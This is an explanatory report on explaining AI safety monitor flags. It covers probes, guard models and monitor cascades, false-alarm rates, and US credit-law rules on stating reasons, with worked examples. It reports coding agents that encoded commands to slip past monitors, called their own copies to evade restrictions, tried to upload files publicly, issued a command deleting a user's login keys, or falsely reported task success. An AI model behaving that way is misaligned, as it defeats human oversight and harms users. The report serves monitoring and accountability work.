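# Explaining an AI safety monitor's flags so that people can contest them and act on them

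## Safety monitors, their flags and the people who act on them

A safety monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states for danger and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The AI system may then refuse the request, the session may pause, or a person may read the transcript (the record of what the user asked and what the AI system did) and decide what to do. AI companies run monitors in addition to safety training because training alone does not reliably stop a model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack.

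A flag alone doesn't explain why the monitor raised it. The person whose request the monitor blocked, the engineer who maintains the monitor and the reviewer who has to decide the case would all like to know. If the monitor's score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into one part for each input, and anyone can list the largest parts as reasons, much as a US lender lists the main reasons for refusing a loan. It is harder to determine whether such a list helps or misleads those people than to compute it.

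### Kinds of monitor

The linear probe is the kind of monitor that needs the least computation. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

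A trained text classifier, which developers often call a guard model, is a separate model trained on examples of safe and unsafe text. It takes in a prompt or a response and returns a label. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are well-known open guard models.

The remaining kind of monitor is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to look for misconduct in a transcript. It needs no special training, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found it a reasonable choice where computing power is plentiful, though probes did substantially better given enough training data. However, using a model as capable as the one being monitored to check every exchange could double the cost of the service.

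Which kind of monitor works best depends on the job. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared guard models with probes on transcripts of agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file system or a payment service. An agent might, for example, pay an invoice that a user only asked it to review. The vendor and the amount are correct and no single message looks harmful, but nobody authorised the payment. On pairs of transcripts that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, the guard models' outputs did no better than chance at picking out the unsafe one. But a single direction in the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

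Across six benchmarks, a linear probe reached a macro-F1 of 80.7, against 62.3 for the strongest open guard model. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Much of the probe's lead came from training on examples from the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson kept each benchmark out of training entirely, the plain probe scored about the same as the guard model (62.6 against 61.1).

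### Monitors in use

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was checking 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the model's developers and users want. Most of the rest came from bespoke or local setups. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. More severe flagged cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

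The monitor found, among other behaviours, agents that encoded commands to slip past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated script had sent an agent the same question, what time it was, hundreds of times. The agent began to reply with its own instructions, including a command to delete the user's login keys. The flag was correct, but people disagreed about how to explain the behaviour. OpenAI attributed it to extreme confusion, while some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the prompts stop.

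OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes a longer chain, with activation probes as the bottom layer, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass on whatever looks concerning.

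Google and Anthropic use probes to detect misuse by customers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They recommend a cascade that combines a probe with a prompted language model. Requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold go through, those above an upper threshold count as harmful, and the language model decides the cases in between. In their tests, such a cascade used the language model for less than 10% of requests and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and one version cost about a fiftieth as much. Attackers who adapted to the defence still often got through.

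Anthropic's production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also uses a linear probe first and follows it with a combination of a probe and a separate classifier that covers the whole exchange. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that both systems deal with misuse, so neither addresses a model that learns to evade the probe monitoring it.

With these designs, there may be no single score to explain. In a cascade, a list of the factors behind the probe's score may explain only why a case went on to the next stage. If a language model then made the final decision, that decision may have had a different basis, and there is no short list of weights to inspect.

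### From score to flag

A linear monitor computes its score as

z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where each xᵢ is the value of one feature, wᵢ is the weight on that feature, and b is a constant. A feature can be an activation dimension, a named concept or a recorded fact about the case. Most systems then squeeze z into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and raise a flag if the result exceeds a threshold τ. The squeezing never changes the order of cases, so a threshold of 0.5 on σ(z) is the same as a threshold of 0 on z. The reasons can therefore stay on the scale of z, where everything adds up.

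A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value in this case and its value in a baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the baseline value. The baseline may be an average transcript or a particular comparison case (the choice matters a good deal, and there are several candidates). Suppose a toy monitor for coding agents has b = −4, a threshold of 0 on z, and three features:

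| Feature | Weight | This case | Baseline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that touch login credentials | 1.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Encoded commands | 2.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| User approved network access (1 = yes) | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This case scores −4 + 3 + 2 − 0 = 1, which is above the threshold, so the monitor raises a flag. The baseline scores −4.1, so the difference is 5.1, which equals the sum of the three contributions. The approval feature in the last row has a value of zero and adds nothing to the raw score, but it still counts against the agent because the average user had given an approval that this one had not.

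The same algebra holds for a probe on activations. In the simplest version, the probe averages each activation dimension over all the tokens and then applies the weights, so xᵢ is an average. A reviewer can therefore also split the score exactly by token to see where in a long transcript it came from, but this split doesn't explain what an individual dimension, such as dimension 2,113, means.

Two cases with the same score may also have quite different things wrong with them. Jiao and Anderson found that harmful content and unsafe tool use lie along nearly perpendicular directions in a model's activations, and a linear probe can put weight on both.

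Many probes are not linear, and the exact split does not work for them. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps only the highest average. No fixed set of weights on the activations reproduces that score. They adopted such designs because simpler probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so a company may not want to deploy the monitor that is easiest to explain.

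### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a monitor that seems very accurate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a company runs a monitor over 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which produces 80 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 out of 1,080, or about 7%. A reviewer would have to read 13 or 14 flagged transcripts, on average, to find a bad one.

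In general, if π is the share of cases that are bad, r the share of bad cases the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless cases it flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Test reports tend to give r and f. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, scores language-model monitors by miss rate, which is 1 − r, and false alarm rate, which is f. Precision depends heavily on how common bad cases are, but r and f do not. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. In the example, a monitor that caught every bad transcript would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise precision to 44%.

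Published results look better mainly because the tests contain a far higher share of bad cases. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond their instructions, 8.1% of the test cases are bad. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of them and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A guard based on fixed text patterns caught 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so 91% of its alerts were false. If the judge kept the same error rates where one transcript in 10,000 is bad, about one alert in 590 would be correct.

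*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumed a similar share of bad cases, 8%. To meet what it called a lenient standard, a model had to catch at least three quarters of the bad cases, and at least 70% of its flags had to be correct. No model it tested met both requirements.

A monitor whose flags are often wrong can still be useful if a person checks them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they have failed. A lightweight classifier that flagged the most suspicious 10% of transcripts caught 72% of these false successes, compared with 13% for the strongest language-model judge. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, so the paper recommends using it to sort cases for human review and advises against letting it act alone.

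Further stages of checking also help. Suppose a second monitor checks the 1,080 flags in the first example and passes on 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The reviewer now gets 72 true flags and about 50 false ones, a precision of 59%, but the second monitor misses eight bad transcripts that the first one caught. The gain is smaller if both monitors make the same mistakes, which may well happen. Harmful cyber requests closely resemble ordinary defensive security work, so the probe and the language model that checks its flags can misjudge the same requests.

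### Who needs a reason, and for what

The flagged person, meaning the user or customer whose request, account or agent set off the monitor, wants to know whether the flag was wrong. This person often has facts that the company lacks, such as a contract to test the server described in the request. An engineer wants to know what is broken. The engineer can learn little from one false alarm, but a hundred with the same top-ranked feature suggest a bad weight or a gap in the training data. The reviewer has to decide whether to believe a particular flag, perhaps in a few minutes, and knows that most flags are false. A list of activation dimensions might help the engineer but be useless to the other two.

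*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justification, recourse and contestability as purposes of explanation. The distinction is useful for explaining a monitor's flags, although the paper's examples come from hiring, lending and medicine.

Justification concerns the use of a model as a whole. The developers and the institution have to show that the model is reliable and fair, and that the institution may legitimately use it. Their evidence is the model's track record, which for a safety monitor would include its error rates on, say, legitimate security work.

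Recourse is a person's ability to get a better result next time by changing something. A rejected job applicant, for instance, learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Huang and Grote observe that recourse assumes a cooperative setting, in which the person accepts the decision as sound and wants to meet its terms. That assumption fits a safety monitor poorly, since advice on how to avoid the next flag is just as useful to an attacker.

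Contestability looks back at a decision already made. Huang and Grote define it as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked, and they count review, correction and a rerun of the procedure as forms of revocation. Here the relationship is adversarial. The person suspects an error and has to find it, while the institution may prefer that nobody does. (They doubt that counterfactual explanations, statements of what change to the input would have changed the result, are enough for this without further support.)

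Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how good the information has to be. The triggering standard requires it to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. The overturn standard is higher and requires enough information to reverse the decision. Their account of contestability uses the triggering standard.

The triggering standard is easy to meet when a monitor looks for rare events, because most of its flags are likely to be false. Huang and Grote allow that information about a model's uncertainty can support a challenge even though it explains nothing. If 93% of a monitor's flags are false, anyone it flags can cite that figure to show a serious possibility of error, including the 80 people it flagged correctly. The figure may be a good reason to review every flag before anything irreversible happens, but it doesn't show which flags to overturn. For that,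 somebody has to produce facts about the case, and a list of what contributed to the flag is useful to the extent that it shows which facts to check.

Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. This fits a probe that blocks a request as soon as the score crosses the threshold, but it fits less well when the monitor only advises a person, as many do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user is then both the flagged person and the reviewer, and has little need to appeal.

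A challenge is harder when someone else reviews the flag. The reviewer can make a poor decision on a sound flag or a good decision despite a bad one, so the flagged person would need to know how the reviewer used the flag as well as why the monitor raised it. Huang and Grote set this problem aside, saying it deserves its own paper. Human review also limits how much contributions can help with an appeal, because they explain the monitor's score but not how the reviewer interpreted it.

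## What credit law requires of a stated reason

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Some take those reasons from a credit score that adds up points for separate factors, as a linear monitor's score does. This rule doesn't require an AI company to explain why its monitor blocked a request. But regulators and courts have spent five decades deciding which reasons are good enough, and many of their answers carry over to a monitor's flags.

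### How lenders came to owe reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. It also gave applicants a right to specific reasons when a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, revoking it or changing its terms. The letter that tells the applicant about the action is called an adverse action notice.

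In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a vague notice and quoted a Senate report on what Congress hoped to achieve by requiring lenders to give reasons. Lenders who knew they had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. Applicants would learn where they fell short, for example that they had moved to the area too recently or already owed too much. They could also correct any wrong or incomplete information the lender had used.

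Telling an applicant where they fell short serves what Huang and Grote call recourse, and correcting a lender's mistake is close to what they call contestability. The same notice has to serve both purposes, but they require different information. An applicant who wants to qualify next year needs to know how much income would be enough, while one who suspects a mistake needs to know what income the lender thought they had.

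Much of the criticism in Congress concerned cost. In the White House's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), a file of agency advice to President Ford, the federal Office of Consumer Affairs expected the extra cost to be negligible, since the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) already made nearly all the same lenders write to people they had rejected because of a credit report. That estimate covers adding a few lines to a letter but not finding out what the reasons were, which may cost much more for a lender with a complicated model. The final bill let lenders that handled 150 or fewer applications a year give their reasons orally.

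When the Federal Reserve Board added credit scores to its model notices in 2011, some lenders asked for wording that said they "may have used" the applicant's score, because it can be unclear whether a loan officer who saw a score relied on it. The Board refused in its rule (Federal Register, 2011) because such wording would probably confuse consumers and make the notices much less valuable. Under the rule, a score counts as used unless it played no role in the decision. It can be similarly unclear whether a reviewer who saw a monitor's score before deciding a case relied on it.

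### The rule and its official interpretation

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B puts the duty into effect. The Federal Reserve Board first wrote the regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

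The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes wording that bars a lender from telling applicants only that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to achieve a qualifying score. A company would make the same mistake by telling people only that their request scored above its danger threshold.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender based its decision on a credit score, the reasons may relate only to factors in that score, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor, for example "age of automobile", even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

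The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It leaves lenders some choice in how to pick the reasons, and both methods it describes compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant can guess that, but a reason like "age of automobile" is less clear. They can check whether the lender had the right age for the car, but may not know whether an older or a newer one would have helped. The minimum notice therefore helps applicants find errors more than it helps them plan their next application.

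The interpretation also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score also used some of those facts. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. These rules fit the cascades of monitors described earlier well. When a probe's result is inconclusive and the request goes to a language model that blocks it, the user should get reasons from both.

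### Reasons for a score and reasons for a decision

*Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (Ammermann, 2013) compares the duty in Regulation B with a separate one in the FCRA. Under the FCRA, when a credit report contributes to a refusal, whoever made the decision must tell the person which agency supplied the report. The person can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute what is in it. The FCRA applies not only to lenders but also to employers, landlords and insurers who use such reports.

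Since 2011, anyone who uses a credit score in such a decision must also disclose the score and its "key factors", which the statute defines as all the relevant elements or reasons that hurt the score, in order of their effect on it. The list is generally limited to four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. For a linear score, this is essentially a ranked list of contributions.

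Key factors don't satisfy the ECOA, however, because they explain the score, and the ECOA requires reasons for the lender's decision. The two sometimes match, but as Ammermann notes, a lender may refuse someone because of their income or employment, which may not affect the credit score. A monitor's contributions likewise explain only its score, so when a reviewer makes the final decision, the user would also need the reviewer's reasons.

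### A vague reason in court

In September 1980, Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old with two sales jobs in New Orleans, applied to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) refused in a form letter that gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". GMAC's credit supervisor had actually decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had no record of sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require.

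GMAC had also used a credit report with two mistakes. The report listed one of Fischl's current jobs as a past job and recorded an account in good standing with the retailer Sears as only an inquiry. GMAC did not disclose in its letter that it had used a report. Fischl found out by getting his own file and calling the company. He soon got the loan from a local bank at a lower rate.

The trial court ruled for GMAC because the wording of its letter resembled an entry on the Federal Reserve Board's sample checklist. The Fifth Circuit reversed. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct wrong information or protect himself against discrimination, so the notice defeated Congress's purposes in requiring it. GMAC had given him fuller reasons by telephone, but the court held that this did not make up for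 the inadequate letter.

A more precise reason could also have misled Fischl. He was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, but GMAC ignored payments on property loans when it judged applicants. If GMAC had told him in its letter that he had no record of large monthly payments, he could reasonably have thought this was false. A reason can accurately reflect the lender's method and still mislead someone who doesn't know how the lender defines the factor. The toy monitor described earlier could cause the same confusion with its feature for whether the user approved network access. If that feature counted only approvals given in a settings menu, a user who had typed "yes, go ahead" in the chat would think the reason was wrong.

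### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Credit models have become more complex since Fischl's case, and the CFPB has at times emphasised different aspects of the same rule. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, describes an early CFPB blog post that emphasised flexibility. Because a lender need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, it can use a model if it knows the main reasons for the model's decisions, even if those reasons make little sense to the applicant.

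In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations, which approximate a model's behaviour after the fact, must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. It added that this may be impossible for some models.

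A linear monitor avoids this problem because its contributions are exact. A company with a non-linear probe would have to approximate the contributions or explain the flag another way.

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the closest reason on the checklists in the agency's sample forms if it isn't the factor the lender used. If a model turns someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

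The CFPB argued that precision matters more when the link between a factor and the decision isn't obvious, because the lender doesn't have to explain that link. The same argument applies to monitors. A monitor's notice that cites "cybersecurity policy" is about as uninformative as a credit notice that cites "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In an analysis for lawyers who represent consumers, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, counted 67 documents withdrawn that day. The CFPB explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced the burden on companies, that it was doing less enforcement, and that it would review each document. It did not criticise the reasoning in any particular document.

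NCLC, which wants the old guidance to keep its influence, is right that the withdrawal left the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation unchanged. Lenders must still give specific and accurate principal reasons, and may not simply tick the closest entry on a form. The CFPB withdrew its own applications of these rules, such as the examples about professions and shopping and the warning about approximate explanations, but nothing it put in their place exempts complex models.

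The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended other sections of Regulation B but left section 1002.9 and its interpretation unchanged. NCLC agrees on this point in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), though it attacks nearly everything else about the rule. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, a date that the Government Accountability Office also gives in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule.

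The change may still make the notices less useful against discrimination. According to the new rule, the ECOA doesn't prohibit neutral practices merely because they harm a protected group more than others. A notice can show that a lender relied on a factor that has this effect, but under this reading the applicant would also need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

A separate rule from May 2026 removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Lenders must still give applicants their reasons, but outsiders will find it harder to compare those reasons across many cases.

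### Do applicants understand the notices?

Congress expected the notices to educate people, but there is little evidence from courts and regulators on whether they do, and most of it is indirect. In 1983 the Fifth Circuit quoted *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* (Taylor, 1980) on rejected applicants' severe criticism of the reason "insufficient credit references", which left them to guess what would be sufficient. Three decades later, Ammermann, a bank examiner, wrote that violations of the content rules often involved inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing reasons. This evidence shows that some notices are bad, but it doesn't show whether people understand good ones.

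The advice to stop at four reasons and the Federal Reserve Board's objection to "may have used" are regulators' judgements about what would confuse people. Both are plausible, but neither comes with a test on applicants. In 2020 the CFPB invited teams from the financial industry to design better electronic notices. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that they proposed chatbots, customised videos and advice on what to do before applying again. The participants seem to have thought ordinary notices left a good deal out, but their proposals aren't evidence of how many applicants read a notice, understand it, or use it to correct a mistake.

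The Senate's 1970 version of the FCRA would have made rejected people write in to learn which agency had reported on them. Representative Sullivan objected that some or many would never do so, out of timidity or for other reasons, and Congress made the disclosure automatic. But the 1976 amendments let a lender send only a notice of the right to request the reasons for its decision, instead of the reasons themselves. A company that runs a monitor can likewise show reasons with every flag or supply them only on request. If Sullivan was right, some or many wrongly flagged people would never ask.

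### Four tests for a monitor's reasons

The rules for lenders suggest four tests for the reasons behind a flag. The toy monitor for coding agents can illustrate them.

- Specific: the reason names the factor as narrowly as the monitor scored it. "The agent ran commands that touched login credentials" passes, and "suspicious activity" does not.
- True to the score: the reason names something that the monitor actually scored and that raised the score in this case. A similar entry from a standard list fails, however sensible it sounds.
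- Complete as to principal factors: the list leaves out no major contribution. Encoded commands accounted for 1.8 of the 5.1 points between this case and the baseline, so a list without them would fail.
- Checkable by the recipient: the flagged person can compare the reason with a record and show that it is wrong. A log of the agent's commands would make this possible.

The requirement that reasons be checkable comes mainly from the FCRA, which gives people access to their credit report, and from *Fischl*. The other tests come from section 1002.9. Neither the regulation nor its interpretation sets how much a factor must contribute to count as a principal one, so someone would have to choose a cut-off for a monitor.

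All four tests apply to the stated reasons, not to the monitor. A lender that gives great weight to the age of a car complies with the notice rule as long as it discloses this. Similarly, a monitor could flag people for something irrelevant and still pass every test if the company told them what it was. They could then at least object to it.

### Where the comparison with credit fails

Credit factors are mostly recorded facts that already have names. A lender that scores length of residence has a figure for it, which applicants can check against the date they moved in. The inputs to a linear probe have no such names. Citing "dimension 2,113" would be accurate, but no user could check it. "The request resembled malware development" is easier to understand, but someone had to come up with that description, and it may be no more accurate than the closest entry on a checklist. A probe's stated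 reasons can be both accurate and clear, as a lender's usually can, only if its features can be named reliably enough.

Credit applicants are also rarely adversaries. A notice that prompts someone to pay off a debt gives the lender a safer borrower, but an attacker who learns that encoded commands were flagged may stop encoding them and continue the attack in a way the monitor can't detect. The CFPB's interpretation has no exception for factors that people could exploit, so a company that copied the credit rules exactly would have to reveal them. The company could reasonably give the reviewer the full list of factors and the user a shorter one. However, because most flags are false alarms, most of the users who received the shorter list would have done nothing wrong.

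A lender also has 30 days to work out its reasons, but a probe may stop a request within seconds, so any reasons given with the flag must be calculated automatically.

A flagged person may find it easier to prove a decision wrong than a rejected borrower would. A lender predicts whether an applicant will repay, and the applicant can correct the facts behind that prediction but can't prove that they would have repaid. Many flags concern something that has already happened, such as whether a user authorised a payment or had permission to test a server, and a single document may settle the question.

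## Computing reasons from a linear score

When a monitor's score is a weighted sum, computing the reasons for a flag takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. Choosing the baseline to compare the flagged case with is harder. For the same monitor and case, a different baseline can change which reason ranks first, or make a feature that counted against someone count in their favour.

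### The contribution formula

As before, a feature's contribution is cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the flagged case's score, z(x), and the baseline's, z(r), because the constant b is part of both scores and cancels out:

z(x) − z(r) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

This holds for any baseline. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula as the simplest case of a general method for explaining refused loans.

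A feature's contribution is positive when it raises the score relative to the baseline. This happens when the case has more of something that counts against it, or less of something that counts in its favour. Even a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if the case and the baseline have the same value for it.

The baseline can also be a group of cases. With a linear score, averaging the contributions against every member of the group gives the same result as computing them once against the group's average values. A company therefore only has to store one average per feature. (This shortcut fails for non-linear scores.)

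The formula describes the monitor's arithmetic exactly, but a feature with a large contribution may be unrelated to danger. For example, training can give weight to a feature only because it cancels noise in another feature.

### How lenders choose a baseline

The CFPB describes two methods for picking reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. The lender can use the average for all applicants or only for those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these.

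In a linear score, the points for a factor are wᵢxᵢ, so both methods use the contribution formula with different baselines. Only the sign changes for a monitor, because a high danger score is bad while a high credit score is good. The monitor's near misses, which are cases at or just under the threshold for a flag, correspond to barely approved applicants.

Credit scores usually come with reason codes, which scoring companies compute using a third baseline. According to *Credit Score Reason Codes*, a guide on the consumer website Credit.com, the companies subtract the points a person received on each question in the scorecard from the most points available for that question. The question with the largest difference is listed first.

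This method gives almost everyone reasons for their score. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* notes that people with scores in the high 700s or 800s are sometimes surprised to see negative codes, which generally reflect items where they fell just short of the maximum. *Did You Know*, from VantageScore, another scoring company, adds that only a perfect score comes without any codes. These reasons can explain why a score isn't higher, but they are less helpful for explaining a refusal, because approved applicants may have lost just as many points on the factor where the refused applicant lost the most.

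### One flag and four lists of reasons

Suppose a monitor for coding agents measures four features on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present). Its intercept b is −2.0, and it flags any case that scores above 0. In the case below, an agent handled login credentials and contacted an outside server during a session full of security terms, with little sign that the user had authorised this.

| Feature | Weight | This case | Average traffic | Near misses |
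|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials mentioned | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Outbound network call | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Security vocabulary | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sign that the user authorised the action | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score | | 1.5 | −2.25 | −0.05 |

The case scores 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 2.0 = 1.5, so the monitor flags it. The next table compares it with average traffic, the near misses, a case in which every feature is zero, and the safest possible case. The safest case, equivalent to a perfect credit score, has clear authorisation and a zero for every other feature.

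| Contribution | Against average traffic | Against near misses | Against zero | Against the safest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials mentioned | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Outbound network call | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Security vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sign of authorisation | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 3.75 | 1.55 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Every column adds up to the difference between the flagged case's score and the baseline's, but the main reasons depend on the baseline. If the company gives two reasons, it will cite credentials and security vocabulary when it compares the case with average traffic, but missing authorisation and the network call when it compares the case with near misses. The CFPB accepts both methods from lenders, even though they produce entirely different reasons here.

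They differ because the near misses are unusual too. Most also involve credentials and security vocabulary, as one would expect of system administration or security testing. But they typically show more signs of authorisation, the main thing the flagged case lacked.

Authorisation's contribution changes sign when the baseline is zero. The case contained slight evidence of authorisation, whereas zero means none, so the feature took 0.4 off the score. A reviewer who read this column correctly might conclude that authorisation counted in the agent's favour, while one who read the near-miss column correctly would conclude that its absence was the main problem.

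Contributions against the zero baseline also depend on how the engineers defined the features. Suppose they had recorded missing authorisation (0.8 in this case) with a weight of 2.0, and set the intercept to −4.0. The monitor would give every case the same score as before, but this feature's contribution against zero would be 1.6 instead of −0.4. Its contributions against average traffic and near misses would stay the same, because the baseline values would change along with the case's value.

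Zero often has no natural meaning for activation dimensions. Jiao and Anderson standardise each dimension before applying the weights, by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents the average training transcript. But training data tends to contain a far larger share of unsafe transcripts than real traffic does (42% in their six benchmarks), so this baseline can make a flagged case look less unusual than it is.

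Comparing a transcript with the safest case has the same weakness as the credit codes. Average traffic scores 0.5 for authorisation, so an ordinary harmless transcript loses 1.0 point there and less than half a point on anything else. "No clear authorisation" would therefore be the top reason for the average transcript, so it would do little to explain why the monitor flagged a particular transcript.

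### Which baseline suits which reader

A flagged person will probably want to know why the monitor flagged this case and not others, which is a reason to compare it with cases that the monitor almost flagged. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make a similar argument about refused loans. A refusal notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused instead of approving, and to show applicants where they fell short. Comparing them with an applicant who only just qualified shows this better than comparing them with one who qualified easily. Nair and colleagues' demonstration used an applicant who qualified easily, with a predicted 1.6% chance of default when the limit for approval was 25%.

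However, comparing a case with near misses can hide an error. Suppose the monitor mistook a harmless configuration file for credentials and recorded a value of 0.9 when the correct value was 0. The correct score would be −0.3, and there would be no flag. But credentials contribute only 0.2 against the near misses and rank third, so a user who received only the top two reasons would have no cause to check them. Credentials rank first when the case is compared with average traffic. Someone who wants to contest a flag should therefore also see the values the monitor recorded for all features with large weights.

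The near misses also change whenever the company moves the threshold. If it starts flagging only cases that score above 1, the cases just below that line will have different average values, so a case that it flags under both thresholds may get different reasons.

An engineer comparing flags from different months would do better to measure each one against average traffic, as long as the company keeps that average fixed. Reviewers see only flagged cases and know that most are false alarms. It might help them most to compare a case with earlier flags that reviewers dismissed, because the contributions would then show how it differs from the usual false alarm. Lenders can't easily do the same, because they rarely find out which refusals were mistakes.

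An auditor may want a baseline that isolates one kind of feature. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces the features that reveal a candidate's sex, race or age with the values of the favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone and scores the candidate again. Barach prefers this to the population average, arguing that the average could register bias in a decision that didn't use those features. That can't happen with a linear score, because a feature with zero weight contributes zero against any baseline. A better argument for Barach's baseline is that the comparison is clearer. It shows how a woman would have scored if the software had treated her as a man, whereas the average compares her with a mixture of men and women. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a monitor adds points for writing in a language other than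 English.

Barach also tested whether the share of a score's contributions from such features could identify the decisions those features had changed. This share did worse than chance because it doesn't account for how close the candidate was to the threshold. A contribution of 0.8 could easily have decided a case that scored 0.1, but not one that scored 3.

A company should name the baseline it uses when it gives reasons for a flag. "Mainly because of missing authorisation" is true of this flag compared with near misses but false compared with average traffic. A company that didn't name its baseline could choose whichever one gave the most convenient reason, and the contributions would still add up.

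### When the score is not a weighted sum

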